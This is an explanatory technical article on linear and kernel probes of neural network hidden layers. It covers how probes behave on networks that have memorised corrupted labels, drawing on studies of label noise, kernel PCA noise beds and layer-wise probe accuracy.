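# Linear and kernel probes of intermediate layers, and whether they overfit on networks that have memorised their labels

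## Hidden layers, probes and networks that memorise

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the activations of a trained neural network, without changing the network. If the probe can classify new inputs correctly from one layer's activations, that layer holds the classes in a form that a simple rule can pick out. Researchers developed the method between 2011 and 2016 on image classifiers that worked well. Networks trained on wrong labels are a harder case because they reproduce those labels almost perfectly but do badly on new images. On one view, a probe attached to such a network is bound to overfit and so measures nothing.

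### Layers and activations

A network that classifies images passes each image through a series of layers, and every layer turns one list of numbers into another. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a plain example, a multilayer perceptron, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each digit enters as 784 pixel values. The first layer multiplies those values by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b, and replaces every negative result with zero:

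h = max(0, Wx + b)

Here x is the image and h is the layer's output, a list of 128 numbers called the layer's *activations* for that image. The next layer does the same to h with its own weights, and so on through four hidden layers (the layers between the input and the final output), whose lists are 128, 512, 2,048 and 2,048 numbers long. The length of the list is the layer's feature dimension, d. We can treat the activations as a vector, or a point in d-dimensional space. At the last hidden layer, the 60,000 training images become 60,000 points in a 2,048-dimensional space, and we can ask whether the points for sevens lie apart from the points for ones.

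The output layer produces ten scores, z₁ to z₁₀, one per digit. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀))

The network predicts the class with the largest probability. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where y is the image's label in the training set, whether or not that label is correct. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set.

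To probe a hidden layer, a researcher ignores the later layers and trains a new, much simpler classifier on the hidden layer's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. A probe has its own weights, and training it doesn't change the network. It tests whether the layer carries information about some property of the input, such as which digit it shows, in a form that a simple classifier can use. The property need not be the one the network learned to predict.

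### Training error, test error and overfitting

The training error of a classifier is the share of its training examples that it gets wrong. Its test error is the share it gets wrong among examples held back from training, and the gap between the two is the generalisation error. A classifier overfits when it fits its training examples in a way that does not carry over to new ones. A probe is a trained classifier, so it can overfit whether or not the underlying network does.

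The older rule of thumb for avoiding overfitting was to keep the number of adjustable parameters below the number of training examples. Modern networks exceed that limit. The MNIST perceptron has 5,433,994 parameters, about ninety for every training image, yet when trained on correct labels it classifies 97.87% of new digits correctly. One possible explanation is that training limits such networks to simple solutions, so they cannot use most of their excess capacity.

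Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested that supposition by training networks on random labels. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, with a randomly drawn class, and kept the new labels fixed throughout training. They used the same networks and training settings that worked for the true labels. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test images, about the same as guessing. With true labels, it scored 85.75% on the test images. A perceptron with three hidden layers also fitted the random labels completely. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels and classified 0.11% of the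 test images correctly. Training took longer than on true labels, but only by a small constant factor.

The group then altered the images as well, shuffling the pixels with either the same permutation for every image or a fresh one for each, or replacing the pictures with random noise. The networks still fitted the training data, and they began to fit noise sooner than real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because photographs of one category resemble each other, which makes it harder to give them different labels, while noise images lie far apart.

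The theory of the time could not explain these results. Theorists used Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how well a family of models can fit random labels, to bound the generalisation error. For these networks the measure is near its maximum, so the bound permits any error at all. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates the difficulty. If the family of reachable models were simple, the gap between training and test error would have to be small. Random labels force the test error up, so the training error would have to rise too, but it stayed near zero.

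Training on fully random labels also does not determine how a network behaves on new images. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained twenty convolutional networks (networks that apply small filters across an image) on the same random CIFAR-10 labels from different starting weights. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images, each network grew more confident as training went on, but their predictions increasingly disagreed. This is evidence against the idea that every memorising network gives a new image the label of the nearest training image under some shared measure of distance. Attri and Guth compared only final outputs, so their results are not evidence about the hidden layers.

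### The early rise and the later fall

Most work on memorising uses training sets in which only some labels are wrong. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomised between 20% and 80% of the training labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tracked accuracy at each epoch. Accuracy on held-out images with true labels peaked before the network had fitted much of its training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels.

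They take this to mean that networks first learn patterns shared by many examples and then learn the exceptions. A second measurement supports this interpretation. For each held-out image, they searched for a tiny change to the pixels that would alter the predicted class. The share of images with such a change rose sharply as the network began to fit the noise, which suggests that the boundaries between predicted classes had become more crowded and convoluted.

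Test accuracy can fall a long way during training. Ketha and Ramaswamy's MNIST perceptron passes 90% early in training, even in their 80% corruption setting, but ends at about 32%. So the network could once classify most new digits correctly, despite training on the same bad labels. Test accuracy cannot show whether its hidden layers lose that ability along with its output.

Test accuracy does not always fall late in training when a network memorises noisy labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs while a fifth of the training set consisted of cars with random labels. Small and shallow networks showed the late fall. In larger, deeper convolutional networks it almost disappeared, and test accuracy peaked after the network had fitted every random label. The result held when they replaced the cars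 with randomly labelled cats and dogs. However, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, report the rise and fall for most of the networks they trained, including ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 11 million parameters. They corrupted up to 80% of the labels across ten classes, far more than the one fifth across two classes in the first study. A large network can therefore fit some noise without losing accuracy on new images, but the networks that matter for probing are those that have lost it.

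Here, a "memorising network" is one that fits its corrupted training labels almost perfectly but does poorly on new examples with true labels. For language models, memorisation can also mean reproducing training text exactly, which *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) calls "verbatim memorization".

### Corruption degree

Experimenters describe the amount of label noise by a corruption degree p. With probability p, each training label goes into a draw that picks one of the K classes at random, all equally likely. The draw can return the class that was there before, which happens once in K times, so the expected share of labels that really change is

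p − p/K

With ten classes and p = 80%, 80% − 8% = 72% of the labels are wrong. The other 28% are correct, because 20% were not redrawn and 8% were redrawn but received the correct label again. The averages over three training runs of the MNIST perceptron at each setting were as follows.

| Corruption degree | Labels changed | Labels still correct | Training accuracy (corrupted labels) | Test accuracy (true labels) |
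|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 99.99% | 97.87% |
| 20% | 18% | 82% | 99.99% | 87.38% |
| 40% | 36% | 64% | 99.99% | 73.28% |
| 60% | 54% | 46% | 99.99% | 54.16% |
| 80% | 72% | 28% | 100.0% | 32.09% |
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 100.0% | 9.81% |

Test accuracy stays fairly close to the share of training labels that are still correct. A classifier that copied the label of one similar training image would behave in much the same way, and its accuracy would equal that share if the similar image always showed the same digit. The perceptron's accuracy is four to nine percentage points above that share between 20% and 80% corruption, and no higher than it at 100%.

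At 80% corruption, 28% of the sevens still carry the label 7, while each of the nine wrong labels falls on only about 8% of them. Because the correct label is still the most common, a classifier that took the most frequent label among many similar images could be right nearly every time. This advantage disappears only at 100% corruption, when each label falls on about a tenth of the sevens.

The rule for choosing the new label matters as well as the percentage. "80% noise" changes 80% of labels if the new ones are drawn only from the nine wrong classes, but about 72% if they are drawn from all ten, since some redrawn labels will be correct. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a smaller perceptron on MNIST under several such rules. When they redrew all labels from the ten classes, test accuracy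 was 10.1%, about chance. When they drew only from the nine wrong classes, it dropped to 0.5%. A network cannot do that much worse than chance without having learned something about the true classes, and here it could learn which digit each image was not, because the training labels were always wrong.

### Three sets of labels

A probing experiment on a memorising network uses labels to train the network, to train the probe, and to score the predictions. These three sets of labels can all differ, so a reader needs to know all three to interpret an accuracy figure.

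Even without a probe, a network's measured accuracy depends on whether it is scored against the true or the corrupted labels. At 80% corruption, the perceptron scores 100% on its training images against the corrupted labels and, because it reproduces those labels, about 28% against the true ones. On new images, it scores 32.09% against the true labels. If the test labels were corrupted by the same rule, only about 28% of them would be correct, so a perfect digit classifier would score about 28% against them.

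Adding a probe gives the combinations below. Ketha and Ramaswamy ran versions of all of them.

| Network's training labels | Probe's training labels | Labels used for scoring | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True, on new images | How easily a simple classifier can read the classes from a layer of an ordinary network |
| Corrupted | The same corrupted labels | The same corrupted labels, on training images | How closely the probe fits the labels it was given |
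| Corrupted | The same corrupted labels | True, on new images | How well the probe recovers the true classes with no better labels than the network had |
| Corrupted | True | True, on new images | Whether the layer still separates the true classes, for someone who knows the correct training labels |
| True | Corrupted | The same corrupted labels, on training images | Whether a probe can memorise by itself, on a layer that never had to |

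Ketha and Ramaswamy use *latent generalisation* to mean the score for true labels on new images obtained from a memorising network's hidden layer, and they compare it with the network's own test accuracy. A high probe score on the corrupted training labels shows that the probe has fitted the noise, but the score on new images is needed to tell whether this has reduced its accuracy on them.

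## Kernel principal component analysis of each layer

In *Layer-wise analysis of deep networks with Gaussian kernels* (2010), Montavon, Braun and Müller introduced a way to measure how complex a classifier must be to predict the classes from a layer's activations. They extended the work to more data and larger networks in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks* (2011). The classifier uses only a few summary numbers for each image, and its complexity is the number it uses. Keeping that number small also limits how much label noise the classifier can fit, unless the noise has already shaped the activations.

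### From activations to an error curve

The analysis starts with a trained network and n labelled images. Each image passes through the network as far as the chosen layer, which gives n activation vectors, h₁ to hₙ. A function called a Gaussian kernel measures how similar two of these vectors are:

k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖h − h′‖ is the straight-line distance between the vectors. Identical vectors score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance grows, at a rate that depends on the kernel width σ. Montavon and colleagues call this a "deep kernel" because it compares two images after they have passed through every layer up to the chosen one. At layer 0, it compares the raw pixels.

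Comparing every pair of images gives the kernel matrix M, with n rows and n columns. For 10,000 images it has 100 million entries. The next step is to find the eigenvectors of M, which are the vectors that M stretches or shrinks without turning:

M uᵢ = λᵢ uᵢ

Each eigenvector uᵢ has one entry per image, has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. The kernel principal components are these eigenvectors, sorted by λ from largest to smallest. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the straight directions along which points vary most. The kernel version uses similarities instead of positions, so its components can follow curves. The leading components describe broad differences between groups of images, and the later ones describe increasingly fine detail.

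The researcher then keeps the first d components, where d is the number of components kept, not the length of an activation vector. Each image becomes a list of d numbers, from which a simple model predicts the label. For classification, this is a logistic model, which computes one weighted sum per class and applies softmax. The researcher chooses the weights that make the given labels most probable. The error e(d) is the share of images that the model gets wrong. Repeating the fit for d = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives a curve of e(d) for the layer.

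Both papers give a toy example with twelve points in which the curve falls. The model misclassifies half of the points with one component, a quarter with two or three, and none with four.

To classify an image outside the original n, the model needs that image's value on each component. It gets this from the image's similarities to the n stored images:

fᵢ(h) = (1/λᵢ) × [k(h, h₁)uᵢ₁ + … + k(h, hₙ)uᵢₙ]

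The division by λᵢ is one reason to distrust late components. Their λᵢ values are tiny, so small chance variations in the similarities cause large changes in the result.

### How to read the curve

A curve that drops quickly means the broadest differences among the activations correspond to the classes. If a deeper layer has a lower curve at every d, the layers in between have made the classes easier to read. A deeper layer's curve can also drop faster but level off at a higher error, which happens when the network has concentrated some class information in the first few components and lost the rest. If the deeper layer's curve is higher at every d, the network has added noise or discarded information about the labels.

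The best kernel width typically shrinks as d grows. A wide kernel gives even distant images a high similarity, so a few components capture coarse patterns but cannot fit an intricate boundary between classes. A narrow kernel can fit the boundary but needs many components. A single fixed width would therefore suit one end of the curve better than the other, so Montavon and colleagues try several widths at each d and keep the one with the lowest error.

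The 2011 study used the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the distances between pairs of activation vectors as candidate kernel widths. Taking the widths from each layer's own distances makes layers comparable even when one has more units or larger outputs than another. The choice had little effect on the results.

### Depth and architecture

For the 2011 study, Montavon and colleagues took 10,000 images from MNIST and 10,000 from CIFAR-10, and converted the CIFAR images to greyscale. They trained three kinds of network on each set. The plain perceptron had two hidden layers, each with 1,600 units for MNIST or 3,600 for CIFAR. The pretrained perceptron had the same layers but started from weights that a generative model had learned from the images without labels. The third was a convolutional network. They stopped training each network once it misclassified only 2.5% of its training images,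 so that all the networks fitted their data equally well.

The group then ran the analysis on the same 10,000 images and computed each curve twice. They got the lower estimate by fitting and scoring the model on all 10,000 images. For the upper estimate they used two-fold cross-validation, fitting the model to the labels of 5,000 images and predicting those of the other 5,000. Both estimates used eigenvectors computed from all 10,000 images, so cross-validation held back only labels. The group treats the two estimates as approximate bounds on the error they would find with unlimited data.

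In all three kinds of network, deeper layers needed fewer components to reach a given error. Information about the classes was spread over many components of the pixels and became more concentrated in the leading components with each deeper layer.

The architecture determined where this happened. With d fixed at 10, the plain perceptron separated the MNIST digits from its first layer onwards, while the pretrained and convolutional networks separated them mostly in their last layers. On CIFAR, the plain perceptron made little progress before its last layer, and the other two networks separated the classes over more layers. In the plain perceptron on MNIST, a higher learning rate, smaller layers, a stronger penalty on large weights and longer training each shifted the separation towards the first layers.

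The group also trained networks to detect whether an image had been flipped vertically, and then tried to predict the original classes from their layers. The classes were still easier to predict from the early layers of the pretrained and convolutional networks than from the pixels, but this was not true of the plain perceptron's early layers.

The 2010 study, which used only MNIST, included untrained networks. With 16 components, the error rose from layer to layer in a plain perceptron with random weights, but fell slightly over the first layers of an untrained convolutional network. The architecture therefore affects the curve even before the network is trained on labels.

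### The noise bed

The fitting step has no penalty on large weights, so only the number of components, d, limits the model. The 2011 paper therefore notes that the problem is well posed only when d is far smaller than n. Alain and Bengio, describing the method, also note that overfitting the training set is easy with a Gaussian kernel and enough components. Braun, Buhmann and Müller (2008), in *On Relevant Dimensions in Kernel Feature Spaces*, give an example with points in two dimensions. Adding components keeps lowering the training error, but the test error reaches its minimum at 34 components and later rises.

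Their theory also explains why the leading components are fairly safe. Take one class, say the sevens, and let y be a list with a 1 for each image labelled 7 and a 0 for every other image. We can split this list into two parts:

y = g + ε

Here g is the expected value for each image, and ε is the random remainder. At 80% corruption, g is 0.28 for a true seven and 0.08 for any other digit, so it still separates the sevens from the rest.

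Component i contains uᵢ·g of the signal and uᵢ·ε of the noise, where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and summing the results. If the classes vary smoothly with the kernel's measure of similarity, uᵢ·g shrinks about as fast as λᵢ, so nearly all the signal is in the leading components.

Noise spreads differently. The eigenvectors depend only on the inputs, so they are independent of the label noise. If the noise in each label is independent and has variance s², then

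Var(uᵢ·ε) = (uᵢ₁² + … + uᵢₙ²) s² = s²

because the squares of a vector of length 1 add up to 1. Every component receives the same amount of noise on average, and d components together receive a fraction d/n. On a plot of label information by component, the noise forms a flat level from which a few leading components stand out. Braun and colleagues call this level the "noise floor", and the 2011 paper calls it the "noise bed".

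With 10,000 images, ten components capture 10/10,000, or about 0.1%, of the variance in purely random labels, and 5,000 components capture half. A classifier using 5,000 components would reproduce well over half of the random labels, because it can classify an image correctly without capturing all the variance in its label. It only needs to give the right label the highest score.

The fraction d/n is exact on average when all labels are random. At lower degrees of corruption, noise varies between images, but Braun and colleagues show that no component's noise variance can exceed that of the noisiest single label.

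Montavon's doctoral thesis, *On Layer-Wise Representations in Deep Neural Networks* (2013), uses this result to read noise from the curve. When e(d) is a squared error, it equals the label information in all the components left out, so a flat noise bed appears as a straight downward slope. Montavon tested this on MNIST digits overlaid with a fainter, unrelated digit, using 1,000 test images near a boundary between classes. After about 100 components the curves became almost straight, and the slope grew gentler from layer to layer as the networks filtered out the second digit. In this experiment the labels were correct and the noise came from the images, but any part of the labels that the kernel cannot resolve from the activations appears as noise in this analysis.

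### Comparing networks with visual cortex

The leading components change little with the number of images, so the method suits small datasets. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2013), in *The Neural Representation Benchmark and its Evaluation on Brain and Machine*, used it to compare networks with the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. They recorded activity at 168 sites in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and at 128 sites in V4, an earlier stage. They treated each area's responses as an activation vector.

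The task was to sort computer-generated images into seven categories, such as cars and faces, with low, medium or high variation in the objects' position, size and pose. Each score is the area under the accuracy curve 1 − e(d), where e(d) is a squared error.

| Source of the activations | Low variation | Medium variation | High variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT cortex | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| V4 cortex | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
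| Simple model of V1, the first visual area of the cortex | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet network of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The ImageNet network nearly equals IT cortex at medium variation and passes it at high variation. These scores look better than they are because Cadieu and colleagues fitted and scored the model on the same images and measured the area under the whole curve, including the part where d approaches n and the model can fit any labels. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, then accuracy on labels unrelated to the activations would follow the line d/n and give an area of 0.5, only slightly below the V1 model's 0.52.

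In a follow-up, *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) avoided the problem by keeping all the components and controlling complexity with a penalty on the fitted function. They scored each image with a model fitted to all the other images. The V1 model's score stayed close to zero at every level of complexity.

To make the comparison with the brain fair, the group reduced each network to 80 features and added noise to match the recordings. One network, which Zeiler and Fergus published in 2013, then matched 80 recording sites in IT cortex. A linear classifier trained on 80% of the images and tested on the rest gave a similar result, so the finding did not depend on the Gaussian kernel.

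Others used the curves to check new ways of training networks. *Learning Feature Hierarchies with Centered Deep Boltzmann Machines* (2012) applied the analysis to a family of generative models. Kulkarni and Karande (2017), in *Layer-wise training of deep networks using kernel similarity*, applied it to networks they had trained one layer at a time. They plotted training and test error separately, and both fell with depth. However, Kulkarni and Karande fixed the kernel width at 1 instead of choosing it for each d.

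### When the network has already learned the noise

The noise spreads evenly only if the eigenvectors are independent of it. That holds for raw pixels but may not hold for activations. Training fits the network's weights to the labels, so the activations for a training image can depend on that image's own label, even if the label is wrong.

The 2011 design has a weakness because it analysed the images that the networks had trained on, and cross-validation does not fix this. Suppose a network memorises random labels for 10,000 images, and its last hidden layer gathers the images into ten tight clusters, one for each label. About ten components are enough to describe the clusters, so a model fitted to those components for 5,000 of the images would predict the random labels of the other 5,000 almost perfectly, because the network has already grouped both halves by label. Both estimates of e(d)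 would be near zero, even though the network would classify new images no better than chance.

The 2011 networks were trained on correct labels, but the same weakness affects the CIFAR results. Those networks misclassified only 2.5% of their training images. When the group trained the same architectures on the full greyscale CIFAR set and stopped early to limit overfitting, the test errors were 48.1% for the plain perceptron, 46.8% for the pretrained one and 32.4% for the convolutional network. Networks trained on only 10,000 images are unlikely to have done better. The low curves in the last layers must therefore partly reflect how closely the networks fitted their training images. The concern is smaller for MNIST, where the corresponding test errors were between 0.9% and 1.6%.

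The 2010 study does not have this problem. Its networks trained on 45,000 MNIST images. The analysis used 2,500 other images to compute the eigenvectors and fit the model, and a further 7,500 to measure the error. The error still fell with depth, so the first of the two main findings holds on new images, at least for MNIST.

Neither study trained a network on random labels. The closest experiment is in *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks* (Imani, Hu and White, 2021). They decomposed the data directly into its main directions, which is equivalent to using the dot product of two vectors as the kernel instead of a Gaussian. They took 10,000 MNIST images from two digit classes and shuffled the labels. The shuffled labels were spread roughly evenly over the directions of the raw pixels, as the theory of the noise bed predicts.

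They then trained a network with three hidden layers on the shuffled labels for 1,000 epochs. After training, the same labels lay mostly along the leading components of the last hidden layer. The method treats these components as signal, so keeping d small would no longer stop a probe from fitting the noise.

With correct labels, the same concentration makes a layer useful. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports this concentration on MNIST with another kernel, which compares images by how the network's output for each responds to small changes in the weights. The leading eigenvectors were uncorrelated with the labels before training and correlated with them afterwards.

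The first layer may fit less of the label noise. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that the main directions of the first-layer weights lined up with the principal components of the input images, which do not depend on the labels.

In the shuffled-label experiment, Imani and colleagues tracked only the labels on which the network had trained. They did not test whether the layers still separated new images of different digits, which a layer can do even when it groups its training images by their wrong labels.

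## Linear classifier probes

In a 2016 paper, last revised in 2018, Alain and Bengio trained one linear classifier per layer instead of using a kernel, its eigenvectors and a chosen number of components. A linear probe needs little enough computation to use on networks trained on more than a million images, and it has become a standard way to evaluate what a network has learned. But it has no equivalent of the limit on components, so how much it can fit depends on the size of the layer and on how the researcher trains the probe.

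### The classifier and its training

For a layer with activations h, the probe computes a probability for each class:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

W is a matrix with one row for each of the K classes and one column for each of the d activations, and b holds one constant per class. The probe therefore has Kd + K parameters. At the last hidden layer of the MNIST perceptron, where K is 10 and d is 2,048, it has 20,490.

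The output layer of an ordinary classification network is also a linear classifier, and Alain and Bengio regard the hidden layers as steps that prepare the data for it. A probe on an earlier layer measures how far that preparation has progressed.

The researcher trains a separate probe for each layer by minimising cross-entropy on labelled examples. Networks learn by passing derivatives of the loss backwards from layer to layer, so if the probe's derivatives entered the network, its layers would adapt to the probe. To prevent this, Alain and Bengio either block the derivatives where the probe joins the network or update only the probe's parameters, W and b. Their diagrams mark the join with a diode, which lets current through in only one direction. The Inception network also has classifiers attached to intermediate layers, called auxiliary heads, but their derivatives do flow back and help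 to train the layers below.

The training problem is convex. For one example with label y, and with scores z = Wh + b, the cross-entropy is

−log p_y = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)) − z_y

The first term is a convex function of the scores and the second is linear. Because h is fixed, the scores are linear in W and b, so the loss is a convex function of the probe's weights. Every local minimum is therefore a global minimum, and training approaches the same lowest loss from any starting weights. If the probe on layer 5 does worse than the probe on layer 9 after both have finished training, unlucky starting weights are not the reason. A probe with its own hidden layers would lose this guarantee, and Alain and Bengio thought it premature to use one.

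Because the loss is convex, any local minimum is also the lowest loss, but convexity doesn't always determine the weights. Adding the same vector to every row of W leaves the probabilities unchanged. If some W and b classify every training example correctly, multiplying them by larger and larger numbers brings the loss closer to zero, so the loss has no minimum. Alain and Bengio train the probe until it converges or use held-out examples to decide when to stop early. A probe stopped early may do better on new images than the probe with the lowest training loss.

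Kernel PCA compares every pair of images, so a million images would need a matrix with a trillion entries. A linear probe needs only repeated passes through the images. It can also use a direction along which the activations barely vary, which kernel PCA would place among its late components. However, it cannot learn curved boundaries. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a probe with a Gaussian kernel that recovered the syntax of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

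For other properties, a linear boundary is enough. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 13 language models to tell true statements from false ones. With a million labels, replacing the linear probe with a small network of 256 hidden units made almost no difference on average.

### Why a layer can help without adding information

Probes usually do better on deeper layers, which looks odd from the standpoint of information theory. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) measures how uncertain the label Y remains for an ideal observer who knows the input X and can carry out any computation. Write A₁ to A_L for the activations of the successive layers. Then

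H(Y|X) ≤ H(Y|A₁) ≤ H(Y|A₂) ≤ … ≤ H(Y|A_L)

This is a form of the data processing inequality, which implies that each layer can preserve or lose information about the label but cannot add any. The ideal observer can compute layer 2 from layer 1, so it can learn at least as much about the label from layer 1 as from layer 2.

Entropy doesn't account for the work needed to use information, so Alain and Bengio instead measure how useful a layer is to a linear classifier. They illustrate the problem with a photograph of a lion, shown as a picture and as a hex dump, which is the bytes of the image file written as digits and letters. The hex dump contains everything needed to draw the picture, but a person could recognise the lion in time to escape only from the picture.

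A small example makes the difference exact. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each equal to 0 or 1, and let the class be "odd" when exactly one of them is 1. No straight line separates the odd points (0, 1) and (1, 0) from the even points (0, 0) and (1, 1). Now add a layer with two units:

u = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

v = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The layer sends (0, 0) to (0, 0), both odd points, (0, 1) and (1, 0), to (1, 0), and (1, 1) to (2, 1). If we call the output (u, v), then u − 2v is 1 for the odd points and 0 for the even ones, so a linear probe can classify all four without error. The layer has still lost information, because the two odd points have the same output and we can't tell from it which input was 1.

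Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a general definition. They fix a family V of models that an observer may use. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average value of −log p_y that any model in V can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest value without X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

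If V contains every possible model, the usable information is Shannon's mutual information, which no layer can increase. If V contains only linear probes, H_V(Y|A) is the cross-entropy of the best linear probe on layer A, averaged over the population of examples. In the odd-and-even example, with all four points equally likely, the best linear probe on the raw inputs gives each class a probability of one half. The inputs therefore hold zero usable bits about the class, while the layer's output holds one.

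Xu and colleagues give decryption as another case in which computation creates usable information. They bound the error from estimating I_V on a finite sample. The bound grows with the Rademacher complexity of the models in V, and so with their capacity to fit random labels. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach to data in general and resolves the apparent paradox by limiting the observer's computation.

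Real networks do lose information as it passes through their layers. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) used a linear decoder to try to reconstruct small patches of each convolutional layer's input from the layer's output, in nine networks trained on ImageNet. Among layers with filters wider than one position, the decoder recovered almost all the variance at the first layer, but at the last it recovered only 10% to 40% in seven of the networks, including ResNet-50. These figures are lower bounds, since a stronger decoder could recover more. They also measure how well each layer's own input can be recovered, not the original image.

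### Probes on image networks

The smallest trained network in Alain and Bengio's study has two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, including the output layer. They trained it on MNIST and placed probes before and after each convolution, each pooling step and each activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. Before training, when the weights were random, the test error fell from 8% at the first probe to 2% at a later one. Most of this drop came at the first activation function. After ten epochs, the error fell from each probe to the next, except at one step where it rose slightly.

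Random layers can also make a linear probe less accurate. In a toy experiment, Alain and Bengio drew inputs of 128 random numbers and labelled each input by the sign of a weighted sum of its numbers. The classes were therefore linearly separable, and a linear probe on the inputs was almost perfect. Alain and Bengio then passed the inputs through an untrained 32-layer perceptron. Averaged over 100 datasets, the probe error rose with depth towards 50%, which is chance level.

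On ImageNet, they probed a trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network built from blocks that each add their result to their input. The probe's error on validation images was 0.99 at the pixels and 0.31 at the last block. Guessing among the 1,000 classes gives an error of 0.999, so a linear classifier on pixels is barely useful. In Inception v3, after two weeks of training, the error also fell from almost every probe to the next.

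Probes on these larger networks can be too large to be practical. A convolutional layer applies many filters at many positions, so its output for one image can contain hundreds of thousands or even millions of numbers. Alain and Bengio probed Inception v3 at 17 places, one of which has 426,320 features. With 1,000 classes, a full probe there would need about 426 million weights, more than ten times as many as the network itself has. For the first version of the paper, they saved a copy of the network every hour and planned to train about 20 probes on each copy, but gave up because the training would have taken far too long.

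The later version used a random subset of 1,000 features at each place, which reduced each probe to about a million weights. This made the comparison between layers uneven, because a layer with 4,000 features kept a quarter of them while the largest kept about one in 426. Since convolutional networks usually have their largest outputs near the start, the subsets may have made the early layers look worse than they are. However, 11 of the 17 places had more than 200,000 features, so most of the comparisons were more even than those extremes suggest.

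Another remedy is pooling, which replaces the values at a group of neighbouring positions with a single number, such as their average. The probe's input then shows how strongly a filter responded in a region but not exactly where.

Saving the activations to disk also speeds up training. With ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through the network, but could read saved activations for about 6,000 images a second. For a million images, that cuts each pass through the data from nearly three hours to under three minutes.

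Alain and Bengio also used probes to find a fault in a network. They built a perceptron for MNIST with 128 layers of 128 units, far too deep to train in the ordinary way, and added a skip connection from the input image to layer 64, which also received the output of layer 63. The network could now learn, but probes on every layer showed that the first 63 layers remained unused even after long training. The overall loss could not have revealed this.

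The probe errors in that experiment are training errors. Overfitting can explain a low training error but not a high one, and these errors were high, so the evidence that the first half carried no useful signal is sound.

### Where in a network probes do best

Alain and Bengio concluded that linear separability rises steadily with depth. They explained this as an indirect effect of training, which requires only that the classes be linearly separable at the last layer. This explanation applies only to the labels the network learned to predict, so it is no reason to expect the last layers to be best for other labels.

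Probe accuracy can stop rising well before the last layer, even on the labels the network was trained to predict. *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) trained image classifiers and probed every layer. In VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, probes on CIFAR-10 reached 98% of the network's final accuracy by layer 7. The 34-layer ResNet-34 needed 29 layers to reach 98%. The layers after that point, which the paper calls the tunnel, compress the representations of each class into a tighter cluster.

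The group then kept the networks trained on CIFAR-10 but trained probes to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100, which has different categories. In most cases, probe accuracy was highest just before the tunnel and fell within it. The late layers had discarded differences between images that mattered for the new classes but not for the original ten.

The same distinction appears in language models. Most of them learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. He and Su (2024), in *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, fitted a linear regression for that task at every layer and measured the share of variance left unexplained. It fell by a nearly constant factor ρ per layer:

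PR_l ≈ ρ^(l−1) × PR₁

Here PR_l is the unexplained share at layer l. In GPT-1, an early language model with 12 layers, ρ is about 0.993, so the unexplained share falls by only about 7% from the first layer to the last. The regression predicts each token's position in the vocabulary list, which is an awkward target, so the regularity of the improvement is more informative than its size. Predictions of the current and earlier tokens got worse with depth.

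For other labels, the middle layers often do better. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) scored every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, including classifying, grouping and ranking texts. On nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the last one, with average improvements of 2% to 16%. Some of these tasks don't involve training a probe, but Wu and Wei found the same pattern with linear probes for true and false statements, each trained on 100,000 labels, in seven sizes of Qwen2.5. The best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the network.

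Wu and Wei measured error as the chance that a probe ranks a random false statement above a random true one. At the first layer, the error was 0.40 to 0.48, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Choosing the best layer instead of the last one reduced the error by 0.084 in the smallest model but only 0.018 in the largest.

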